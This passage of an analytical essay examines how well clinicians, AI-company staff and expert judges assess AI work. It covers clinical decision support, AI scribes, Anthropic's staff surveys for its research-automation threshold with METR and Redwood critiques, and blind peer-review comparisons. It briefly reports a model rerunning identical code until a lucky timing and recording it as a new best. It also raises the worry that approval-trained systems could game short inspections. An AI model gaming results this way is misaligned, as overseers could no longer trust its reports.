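Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. The formula above gives about 2,300 patients per group for that, and more are needed if patients of the same officer resemble one another. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.8% would take about 73,000 per group. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, and the team decided not to extend theirs. Fourteen days may also be too short, since a better plan for high blood pressure might prevent a stroke years later. GPT-4o is far behind current models,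 so a newer version of the tool could do better.

### Scribes that relieve more than they save

AI scribes record a visit and draft the clinical note, which the physician then edits. Doctors dislike writing notes, and they tend to like scribes. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* surveyed 263 clinicians at six American health systems. The share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. But everyone in the study had a scribe, so we don't know how many would have improved without one.

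*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles. The trial assigned 238 physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, its rival Nabla, or a control group with no scribe for two months. The record system logged how long they spent on each note, and surveys measured how they felt.

| Change compared with no scribe (95% confidence interval) | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
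|---|---|---|
| Logged time per note | −1.7% (−9.4% to +5.9%) | −9.5% (−17.2% to −1.8%) |
| Task load, on a scale of 0 to 400 | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion, on a scale of 0 to 4 | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

DAX users reported at least as much relief as Nabla users, although there was no clear time saving in their logs. Editing a draft may be less tiring than writing a note from memory, even when it takes as long. Their reports are good evidence that the work felt easier, but not that it took less time.

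Even a physician who timed her notes accurately could overestimate how much time an AI scribe saved her. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, Nabla users' time per note fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, but the control group, which had no scribe, also got faster by 18 seconds. A Nabla user who compared her times before and after would have credited the software with all 41 seconds, when it accounted for about 23. Physicians used Nabla in only about 30% of visits, though, so if the whole saving came from those visits, it was more than a minute per visit, which a heavy user could well have noticed.

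Scribes saved more time in a trial at the University of Wisconsin. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, report on 66 clinicians who started using a scribe in three randomly chosen waves. The share with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%. Logged time in notes fell by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day after the researchers removed some implausible values. With a similar correction, after-hours work fell by about 11 minutes, though the confidence interval just reached zero. Yet in interviews with ten of the clinicians, who used the scribe for most or nearly all of their visits, after-hours work had become "rare". That may have been true for those ten, but it doesn't describe the average participant.

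In a study of more than 300 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, 86.5% thought the AI scribe had reduced their documentation time. The actual savings were modest and did not correlate strongly with the perceived benefits, so discounting every physician's estimate by the same amount would not make the estimates reliable. A manager who gave scribes only to the doctors who were surest of saving time might therefore choose little better than at random. Most of the saving went to physicians who had spent the longest on notes before using the scribe, and a manager could have identified them in advance from their logs.

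The evidence on strain has limits too. Physicians knew whether they had a scribe, and people who expect relief may report it. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review of the wider research, finds that the effect on burnout could plausibly be zero in a new setting and rates the evidence on time saved as low-certainty. Still, a physician's own account is the natural way to measure how tired she feels, whereas other people can measure time or accuracy better than she can estimate them.

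Accuracy is harder for her to judge. Physicians in the Los Angeles trial said that the drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, most often omissions or wrong pronouns. They could report only the errors they had noticed, and an omission is easy to overlook because there is nothing on the page to correct. A doctor could therefore truthfully report feeling less exhausted while signing worse notes than before. The Wisconsin team had a language model score almost 8,000 notes. Their average accuracy score was 4.4 out of 5, but the slides give no matching score for notes written without the scribe. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the 'modest savings' chapter* (2026) covers a separate study of note quality under a headline stating that humans still write better notes.

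### What the clinicians could see

The best testimony from Penda concerns a single patient. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She had already settled on a cold when a yellow alert appeared about his raised heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. Through the stethoscope she heard a whoosh, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri says she would have missed the defect on any other day, and her initial diagnosis is good reason to believe her. Her report is strong evidence that AI Consult helped this child, but not of how often it helps.

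Clinicians were also well placed to say where the tool didn't fit their work. One complained that it gave a red alert for prescribing injections even after the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. Others wanted it to suggest drugs that were available locally, or said it took too much time. The last complaint matches the logs from the first study, in which the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. These complaints deserve attention because they are specific and came from a group that otherwise praised the tool.

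The clinicians were in a much worse position to know how often the advice was wrong. Njeri says it rarely is. Penda's own audit of 100 cases from an earlier version found no harmful advice. But *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support* (2026), which reviewed almost 1,500 encounters with Penda's 2024 tool, found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them. At that rate, an audit of 100 random cases would find no harmful advice less than once in a thousand tries, so the paper's reviewers must have applied stricter standards or seen different kinds of cases. Of the 115 encounters with harmful advice, the advice ended up in the final notes in 67. As in the experiments with planted errors, a clinician who has accepted bad advice has no reason to report it. The Nigerian health workers flagged an AI error in only 0.5% of encounters, perhaps partly because the form made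 them explain each error. In a survey at the end, 56% agreed that the AI had made errors.

Clinicians could not judge whether more patients recovered. Each officer in the second trial had about 90 patients in the analysis, and at a failure rate of 2%, treatment would fail for about two of them. Halving that rate would have been a far larger effect than anyone found for AI Consult. Even then, an officer would have had one failure instead of two in almost three months, and might not have heard about either.

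## AI company staff surveyed on whether a model could replace them

In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked some of its technical staff whether its newest model could do a junior colleague's job, and relied on their answers when deciding whether the model had crossed a safety threshold. Researchers at an AI company build the system they are judging and use it all day, so they know far more about it than Penda's clinical officers, who could not see what happened to most of their patients.

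### Why Anthropic asked its staff

The threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the most serious risks from its models. Under the version that applied to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a model reached "AI R&D-4" if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. Models that capable might speed up AI development so much that Anthropic could no longer assess the risks in time. If a model reached the threshold, Anthropic had to have strong security and explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals its developers never intended.

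Anthropic built a set of automated research tasks to show that its models couldn't do a researcher's job. A model that fails a short, well-defined task can't do that job, but one that passes may still be unable to run a vague project for a week. Opus 4.6 passed most of the tasks, according to its system card (Anthropic's report on its tests of the model), so they could no longer show that it fell short. One task was to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speed-up represented 40 hours of expert work, and Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with experimental scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work.

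Anthropic had included an internal staff survey in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, but for Opus 4.6 the survey became the main evidence. Anthropic argued that the model's effects on real work might be a more accurate guide to its abilities than any fixed set of tasks. That is reasonable, because a researcher who has given the model a messy project has seen something that no short test covers. But in the survey's central question, Anthropic asked staff for a forecast, which is further from anything they had observed.

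### Sixteen answers and five conversations

Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether better scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several of them had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one. For example, some doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, or said it had made them only slightly more productive. After talking to them, Anthropic concluded that each of the five either had meant an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the result as 0 of 16.

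Correcting misunderstandings is sensible, but correcting them on only one side shifts the result. Suppose 20 employees answer, five of whom believe the model could replace a junior researcher, and one in five on each side misreads the question and ticks the wrong box.

| Procedure | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|
| What the employees really believe | 5 |
| Survey alone | 7 |
| Survey, then conversations with those who ticked "yes" | 4 |
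| Survey, then conversations with everyone | 5 |

Following up only with the people who answered "yes" gives a more accurate result than the survey alone. But it leaves mistaken "no" answers uncorrected, so the remaining error always understates whether the model could replace staff.

The same staff estimated how much more productive Opus 4.6 made them. Their answers ranged from 1.3 to 8 times as productive, with a median of 2 times and a mean of 2.5 times. Anthropic's previous surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users and produced higher figures. This time, it deliberately included people from general research and maintenance roles. Both choices have drawbacks, because heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, and light users may not know what the model can do.

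The written comments are more informative than either set of numbers. Staff wrote that the model missed the consequences of changes that the tests didn't cover, struggled to revise a plan after learning something new, and lost track of context in large codebases. Several thought it had enough raw power for the job, since with some hand-holding it sometimes finished in under a day a task that would take a junior employee a week. Researchers could observe all of this directly, but they could only predict how much the scaffolding would improve in three months.

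Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, was unimpressed by the survey. In comments quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, he said he did not expect the model to be dangerous, but he noted that only 11 of the 16 respondents had initially given a strong signal, and he saw clear potential for groupthink and for professional or social pressure.

### Why METR agreed with the conclusion but not the evidence

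Anthropic used the survey again in its February 2026 Risk Report to argue that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR, which ran the developer trials, then reviewed that part of the report, and Anthropic gave METR the questionnaire. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is the most detailed outside examination of such a survey.

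METR's most serious objection to the questionnaire is that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as sixteen who put it at 1%, so the answers don't show whether staff thought the risk was remote or substantial. If a company released five models in a row, each with an independent 30% chance of being over the threshold, staff could correctly answer "unlikely" every time, but the chance that at least one model was over it would be 83%.

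The wording may also have made people more likely to answer "no". The survey's title referred to ASL-4, the safety level at issue, and respondents read in the first line that their answers were a main input for ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered the wording, the small sample and the one-sided follow-up minor problems. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

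METR also found that the figure of 0 of 16 was wrong. One of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no (METR, 2026, summary of the original review). The correct result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no usable answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the error, and dropped the objection from an updated version of its review.

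Even a perfect survey could have missed a dramatic speed-up in research, because AI could cause one without replacing anyone completely. METR gives the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people only choose the direction.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report.

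The review was not fully independent, because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though Anthropic made no redactions. A veto makes published criticism more credible, since a company would want to block criticism, and makes published agreement slightly less credible. METR has said it wants to move to reviews without a general veto.

### Mythos Preview and the fourfold claim

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview followed in April, under a new version of the policy. A model would cross the new threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerated progress, for instance by compressing two years of progress into one. This threshold is closer to the danger that worries Anthropic than the old test of a single junior job, and much harder to meet.

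Anthropic again asked whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher, this time surveying 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on scaffolding. Talking to respondents had lowered the numbers before, and Anthropic suspected it would do so again, but it didn't follow up with them this time.

About 28% of the staff thought replacement by Mythos Preview was possible now or soon, compared with 31% in the first answers about Opus 4.6. Yet Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a striking leap over Opus 4.6. Anthropic surveyed its staff because the automated tests no longer distinguished one model from the next, but the survey didn't distinguish these two either. With so few respondents, it could have missed even a large change in opinion.

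The decision no longer depended mainly on the survey. The main reason Anthropic gives is that its Responsible Scaling Officer, after talking to employees and watching them work, judged that the model was not close to replacing them. Anthropic concedes that it is hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgment, so it published some examples of the model's failures. In one, the model ran about 160 more experiments on a performance task, mostly repeating identical code until it got a lucky timing, which it recorded as a new best. Such examples are easy to check and hard to explain away, but they don't show how often the model fails.

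The card's most quoted figure came from another survey, which asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. The geometric mean, which a few very high answers raise less than they would an ordinary average, was about 4 times. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll, possibly the same one, in which the median answer from 130 research staff was also about 4 times. They were asked to compare their output on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude the low-value extras that inflate many claims of speed. Anthropic found the answer plausible but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

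Earlier estimates were smaller. Anthropic staff reported a productivity gain of 50% in an August 2025 survey, and the median reported gain with Opus 4.6 was 100%. Better models probably account for much of the rise. But nobody timed the work in any of these surveys, and METR's first trial shows that experienced developers can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

Anthropic did check several claims by staff, made in their first weeks of using Mythos Preview, that the model had independently produced a major research contribution. In each case, the contribution was real but smaller than staff had claimed or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In other cases, reconstructing the full timeline made it unclear who deserved the credit. The first accounts were too generous, even though they came from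 expert users describing recent work in their own field. Anthropic notes that it looked only at positive claims, so it would not have found contributions that people had underrated.

Anthropic did trust its staff when they said that AI had contributed little. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the company's models improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as they had before, depending on where the earlier trend is cut off. Anthropic attributed this to human research, partly because the people involved confirmed in interviews that AI had not helped significantly. That may well be true, and Anthropic gave external reviewers more detail than it published. But researchers who say that AI contributed little to a breakthrough are also claiming more of the credit for themselves.

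### From faster staff to faster progress

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in a reply to the card that if the fourfold figure meant what it appears to mean, Anthropic would have been close to its own threshold. The reply, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, begins with a strict definition of uplift, which it calls serial labour acceleration. By this definition, an uplift of 4 means that Anthropic would be just as productive without AI if every technical employee did four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking.

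Redwood's best guess for the real figure is about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. The two estimates may conflict less than they seem to. If an engineer spends half her day coding, and AI makes her coding four times as fast but doesn't speed up the rest of her work, her day's work now takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 4 = 0.625 of a day. She is 1.6 times as fast overall, but she might truthfully say "four times" if she was thinking about the code.

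Redwood then works out what a real fourfold acceleration would do to AI progress. Research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. Redwood assumes that multiplying both by the same number would multiply the pace of research by that number, and that labour matters slightly more:

pace of research = (labour acceleration)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

If staff work four times as fast but computing power stays the same, the pace of research rises only by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.15, because they soon have more ideas than they can test.

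The next step allows for progress that doesn't come from research. Redwood attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, and assumes that faster staff speed up only the first part:

overall progress = ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓ ≈ 1.75

Redwood calls its exponents uncertain and considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The same two formulas then give very different results.

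| Exponent for labour | Overall progress if labour is 4 times as fast | Labour acceleration needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.75 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 3.7 times |

At the top of that range, a true fourfold acceleration would already exceed the doubling of progress that Anthropic gave as an example of dramatic acceleration. Anthropic wrote that doubling progress in this way would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40-fold uplift. Redwood's formulas give that answer only if the exponent for labour is about 0.25, just below the range Redwood considers plausible. Anthropic may have good reasons for such a low value, or it may use a different model, but it hasn't published the calculation. It may also mean only that the uplift reported in its survey, which could mostly reflect respondents' mood, would have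 to reach 40-fold before progress doubled. Redwood would accept that reading if Anthropic stated it.

Redwood describes its own figure of 1.55 as a low-confidence guess, and supports it with an impression that well-informed Anthropic employees would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. The exponents and the split between algorithms and computing power are also judgments. The argument is useful because it connects the survey answer to something observable, the pace of model improvement. If staff were four times as productive in Redwood's sense, models should be improving markedly faster as a result, and Anthropic said that they were not. Either the staff were less productive than they thought, or they meant something weaker by "productive".

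The two groups of critics want different surveys. METR recommends more respondents, neutral wording and letting respondents give any percentage. Redwood would rather have an outside organisation question a few employees who understand the different meanings of uplift than survey an unbiased sample. For uplift, Redwood's advice seems better, because a larger sample would not remove a misunderstanding that most of the staff share. It would not help, though, if the well-informed employees share the misunderstanding too.

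### Product pride and the threshold

Anthropic's staff have reasons to give a high estimate of how much the model improves their work. They helped build it, they may own part of the company, and their colleagues admire people who get a lot out of it. Pride in the model could also lead them to say that it can replace a person, but they have reasons to say that it can't. A "yes" could put the model over a threshold that obliges their employer to take on more safety work, and it would also mean that the model could do the job of a junior colleague, or perhaps their own.

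The results fit these interests very well, because the staff reported an enormous gain in productivity and almost none thought a model could replace them. But honest and accurate staff could have given the same answers. If AI does three-quarters of a researcher's work instantly, she is four times as fast, and the company still needs her for the remaining quarter.

The answers that go against these interests deserve more weight. In the Opus 4.6 survey, they were the 30% estimate of uplift and the five initial answers that replacement was likely or already possible. Anthropic's follow-up conversations removed those five answers, which were already weak evidence because several of the respondents had contradicted themselves elsewhere in the survey. But nobody checked whether the eleven who answered "unlikely" had been equally confused.

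Anthropic had less to lose than it might seem if its staff said "yes", Opus 4.6 could replace them. The model already had the required level of security, and Anthropic had decided to publish a sabotage risk report whether or not the model crossed the threshold, because it found the question so hard to settle. Staff therefore had much less reason to say "no" than they would have if a "yes" meant delaying a release.

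### From opinions to work records

Anthropic's later cards rely less on opinion surveys. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was below the threshold and not close to substituting for its staff. It reached the same conclusion in September in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. That card has no section on a staff survey. The main evidence that the model could not replace staff is still the company's daily experience of using it. Staff found that it often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, and that it often ignored key instructions.

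This testimony can now be compared with results from CoBench, a test built from Anthropic's own work. A model is given the company's code, logs, documents and internal messages as they stood at a past moment, and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against the real cause. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower.

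Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5 on CoBench, although Anthropic's staff had the impression that it was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suspects a problem with the test, because the new model tended to run shorter investigations there. That could be right, but people who had simply warmed to a new model would say the same. A blind trial of the two models on the same problems could settle the question.

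METR had ten working days to test the model before its release and interviewed one of Anthropic's researchers. The model did better than public models overall, with a particularly impressive result on a task of training a small language model quickly. It performed below expert level on the two tasks that needed the most judgment and open-ended reasoning, a weakness the researcher had also described. This agreement is stronger evidence than another survey response would be, because the researcher's opinion could not affect the results of METR's tasks.

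Anthropic has become less sure that it is below the second part of the threshold, dramatic acceleration. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company's August Risk Report described signs of acceleration in automated research. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic said that its research was significantly faster because of Claude but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic keeps many of its measurements of this speedup secret and admits that they lag behind events.

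OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) goes further in replacing opinions with records of what happened. It tracks tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would probably have taken a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once.

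Except when OpenAI estimates the length of a task, these records don't depend on anyone judging how long the work would have taken without AI, which is what professionals judge worst. But researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so the success rate may be high only because they have learned what the agents are good at. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 of 100 tasks succeeded, 20 failed and 40 were unclear, the published rate would be 67%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

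Anthropic publishes a similar measure, in which Claude judges whether a coding session clearly succeeded without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. An engineer who doesn't notice a mistake won't correct it, so some failures may count as successes.

Researchers' behavior can be more revealing than their survey answers. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. The company pays for this, so it is weaker evidence than a developer's refusal of paid work. The decline in requests for human help is more telling. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one stopped holding them. Researchers had little reason to stay away unless they were getting their problems solved elsewhere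 or had given up on them.

OpenAI had announced in autumn 2025 that it wanted an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and in this report it declared that it had one. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim fulfilled a public promise, whereas a similar but stronger claim at Anthropic, that a model can do a junior researcher's job, would have triggered safety obligations. The two companies' verdicts therefore can't be treated as answers to the same question.

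## Experts who judged AI work without knowing its source

Anthropic's staff knew whose model they were rating and had reasons to want particular answers. A blind comparison avoids this problem because the judge doesn't know which of two pieces of work came from AI. One from October 2026 concerns peer review, in which researchers report the faults in a colleague's paper.

### Paid reviewers against Claude

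Journal referees usually work unpaid and often in a hurry. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) wanted to compare AI with people working under much better conditions. They used all 124 eligible papers submitted since 2019 to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives authors feedback before they approach a journal. Specialists in each field chose the reviewers. The service paid the reviewers "well", though the study gives no amount, and told them that good work could lead to another paid assignment. Reviewers had to read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of constructive advice. Ten papers had two reviewers, making 134 human reviews in total.

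Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each paper twice. Once it had the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools. The other time it had a prompt written specially for it and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per paper.

| Judge | What they judged | Knew the source? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model | 134 pairs of reviews | No | Chose the AI review in 132 pairs, no consistent choice in 2 |
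| Three former journal editors | 10 pairs each | No | Chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments |
| 74 authors | Only the human review of their own paper | Yes | 65 rated its quality high or very high |

GPT-5.5 compared each pair of reviews in both orders, and a win counted only if it picked the same one both times. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) points out that a chart in the paper appears to show 134 wins instead of 132, a difference the paper doesn't explain.

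The authors' ratings are ordinary practitioner reports. Authors never rated Claude's reviews, so their satisfaction neither supports nor contradicts the blind results.

The reviews' claims were also checked against the papers. In the version without tools, 57 of 1,039 assessments of Claude's claims found an error (5.5%), compared with 152 of 956 for the human reviewers (15.9%). A claim counted as wrong only if the paper contradicted it, so true but pointless criticisms did not count against either side.

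King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers, which is what authors want from them. They also did not test how well AI advises editors on what to publish. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts their result for improving drafts but thinks an accountable person should still decide what a journal publishes.

Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, collects several objections to the study. An AI system generated the criteria for comparing the reviews, few of the papers were qualitative, and the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. The criteria matter less for the overall rankings than for the scores in each area. The editors' possible lack of specialist knowledge is a bigger problem, particularly because they hadn't read the papers and often couldn't have known whether a criticism was correct.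 But this probably helped the human reviewers, who made more false claims. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that when GPT-5.5 was also given the papers, it still chose Claude's review in at least 132 pairs.

### What blinding removes and what it leaves

Judges who don't know the source can't favor a colleague out of loyalty, mark down a machine because they fear for their jobs, or be swayed by a product's novelty or the name of the company that made it. The Harvard editors knew even less than most blind judges, because they weren't aware that AI had written any of the reviews.

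Knowing the source doesn't always make people harsher on AI. In 2026 the AAAI conference, a large meeting of AI researchers, added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews for each of 22,977 papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) analyses 5,834 responses to an optional survey of authors, reviewers and organisers. Respondents preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy, but found them too long. People enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to respond, and AI researchers may like seeing AI do well. The Harvard result is more convincing because the editors could not have favoured AI for either reason.

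Judges who aren't told the source of a piece of work can still identify it if they recognise a chatbot's style. Length and polish can also sway judges who have never thought about AI. King and Worthington tested for some of these effects. According to Turner, Claude's reviews kept their advantage over human reviews of similar length, and over human reviews rewritten in an AI's style. Length and style therefore can't fully explain the advantage.

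Asking judges about presentation and substance separately is another way to find out how much polish matters. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts who did not know the source compared AI research proposals with papers that human researchers published in 2026. The AI proposals were worse overall, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success. A hurried judge giving a single verdict could easily have missed how large the gap in expected success was.

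Hiding the source also doesn't help judges catch errors that take too long to find. If a wrong figure in a market report takes an hour to trace and the judge has ten minutes, the judge won't mark the report down for it. A system trained to win people's approval might become especially good at producing work that passes a ten-minute inspection.

Careful checking takes a lot of time. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms, or about nine and a half minutes on each. The criticisms came from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. All three AI reviewers did better than the lowest-rated human on correctness, significance and evidence, and they raised some issues that no human had. But they made the same points as one another far more often than the human reviewers did, and the study concludes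 that AI should complement human reviewers instead of replacing them.

That is a less favourable verdict on AI than the Harvard one. The models were older (one was Claude Opus 4.5), but the method may also matter, because someone who compares one AI review with one human review can't notice that a second AI review would have made many of the same points. A journal that replaced three human reviewers with three AI reviews might therefore lose more than the Harvard comparisons suggest.

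### Why AI can win comparisons and still fail clients

OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in 2025, uses blind comparison to evaluate AI work in 44 occupations. Experienced professionals read a task from their own line of work and compare two deliverables for it, such as legal briefs or spreadsheets, one by a person and one by AI. They pick the better one or rate the two equally good, without knowing which the AI produced.

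The Remote Labor Index uses paid freelance projects, including 3D models, architecture, video, audio and web apps. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or an average of $600 per project. Evaluators at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, not actual clients, judge whether a paying client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. They compare each result with the professional's version, which serves as the standard, so the comparison is not blind.

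The same model can score very differently on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in about 71% of GDPval comparisons. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 2.5% for the same model on the Remote Labor Index.

Scores on the freelance projects have since risen quickly.

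| Model | Projects at least as good as the professional's |
|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last two rows come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

The gap exists partly because the tests cover different work, and a model that writes excellent reports may be poor at animation. The standards also differ. A GDPval judge can prefer a report with one bad chart because the rest is much better than the rival's, but a client may refuse a house plan with one missing staircase.

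Suppose a project has ten parts and the client will reject it if any of them is wrong. A system that gets each part right 70% of the time, independently, will complete about 3% of projects (0.7¹⁰). At 90%, it will complete about 35%. Acceptance rates can therefore stay near zero while a system steadily improves, and then climb fast. In the early stage, a professional who says that AI writes better reports than her colleagues may be right, and so may one who says that she can't hand it a whole project.

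Even a high score on both tests would not show that AI can do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Somebody has already worked out what the client wants and collected the files.

### How often expert judges are wrong

Judges also make mistakes unrelated to the work's source or polish. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how far experts agree about which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 135 proposals, so the experts never compared human work with AI work. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Each researcher spent about ten minutes on a proposal, including the discussion.

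Baig and colleagues then compared each researcher's preferences with those of researchers outside the discussion. Coin flips would agree half the time.

| Preferences | Agreement with other researchers |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strongly confident, after discussion | 68% |
| Final set of 92 pairs | 77% |

Discussion improved agreement only for researchers who still felt strongly confident afterwards, so confidence was a better guide here than it was for Oskamp's psychologists. The final set also required the scores to differ by at least two points.

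The 77% is how often the experts' scores matched the preference of one confident colleague, who could be wrong, though Baig et al. call it the experts' estimated accuracy. It covers only pairs of proposals with a clear favourite, and agreement would be much lower for typical proposals. On 50 of the pairs, where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

AI judges did worse. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and most were close to chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), none did clearly better than chance. Reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 points, so King and Worthington were right to show GPT-5.5 each pair in both orders. GPT-5.5's task, choosing the better of two finished reviews, may well be easier than predicting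 researchers' taste in proposals.

Random mistakes by judges make a real difference in quality look smaller. If AI's work is truly better in a share p of pairs, and judges pick the better work with probability a, then

share of judgments that favour AI = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a)

If AI's work is better in 80% of pairs and judges pick the better work 77% of the time, they will choose the AI's work in 66% of pairs (0.80 × 0.77 + 0.20 × 0.23).

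| Judges' accuracy | Judgments that favour AI when its work is better in 80% of pairs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 80% |
| 90% | 74% |
| 77% | 66% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 50% | 50% |

Judging more pairs would make the 66% more precise but no closer to 80%. Having three judges vote on each pair would bring it closer. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 87% of the time, and the result rises to 72%.

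Mistakes that tend to favour one side are more dangerous because they can reverse the result. Suppose the human's work is better in 60% of pairs. Judges can tell which piece is better in half of all pairs, and in the other half they choose the more polished piece, which is the AI's 90% of the time. They will favour AI in 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 90% = 65% of pairs, even though its work is usually worse. Adding more judges with the same taste for polish wouldn't correct this.

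GPT-5.5 chose Claude's review in 132 of 134 pairs, which it could not have done if it often erred at random. Either Claude's reviews were better almost every time, or GPT-5.5 consistently rewarded some feature that AI reviews have and human ones lack. The lower rate of false claims and the editors' choices support the first explanation. But even if the editors' 30 judgments were independent, they would be compatible with editors preferring Claude's reviews anywhere from about 70% to 95% of the time.

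### Judges who had already answered the question

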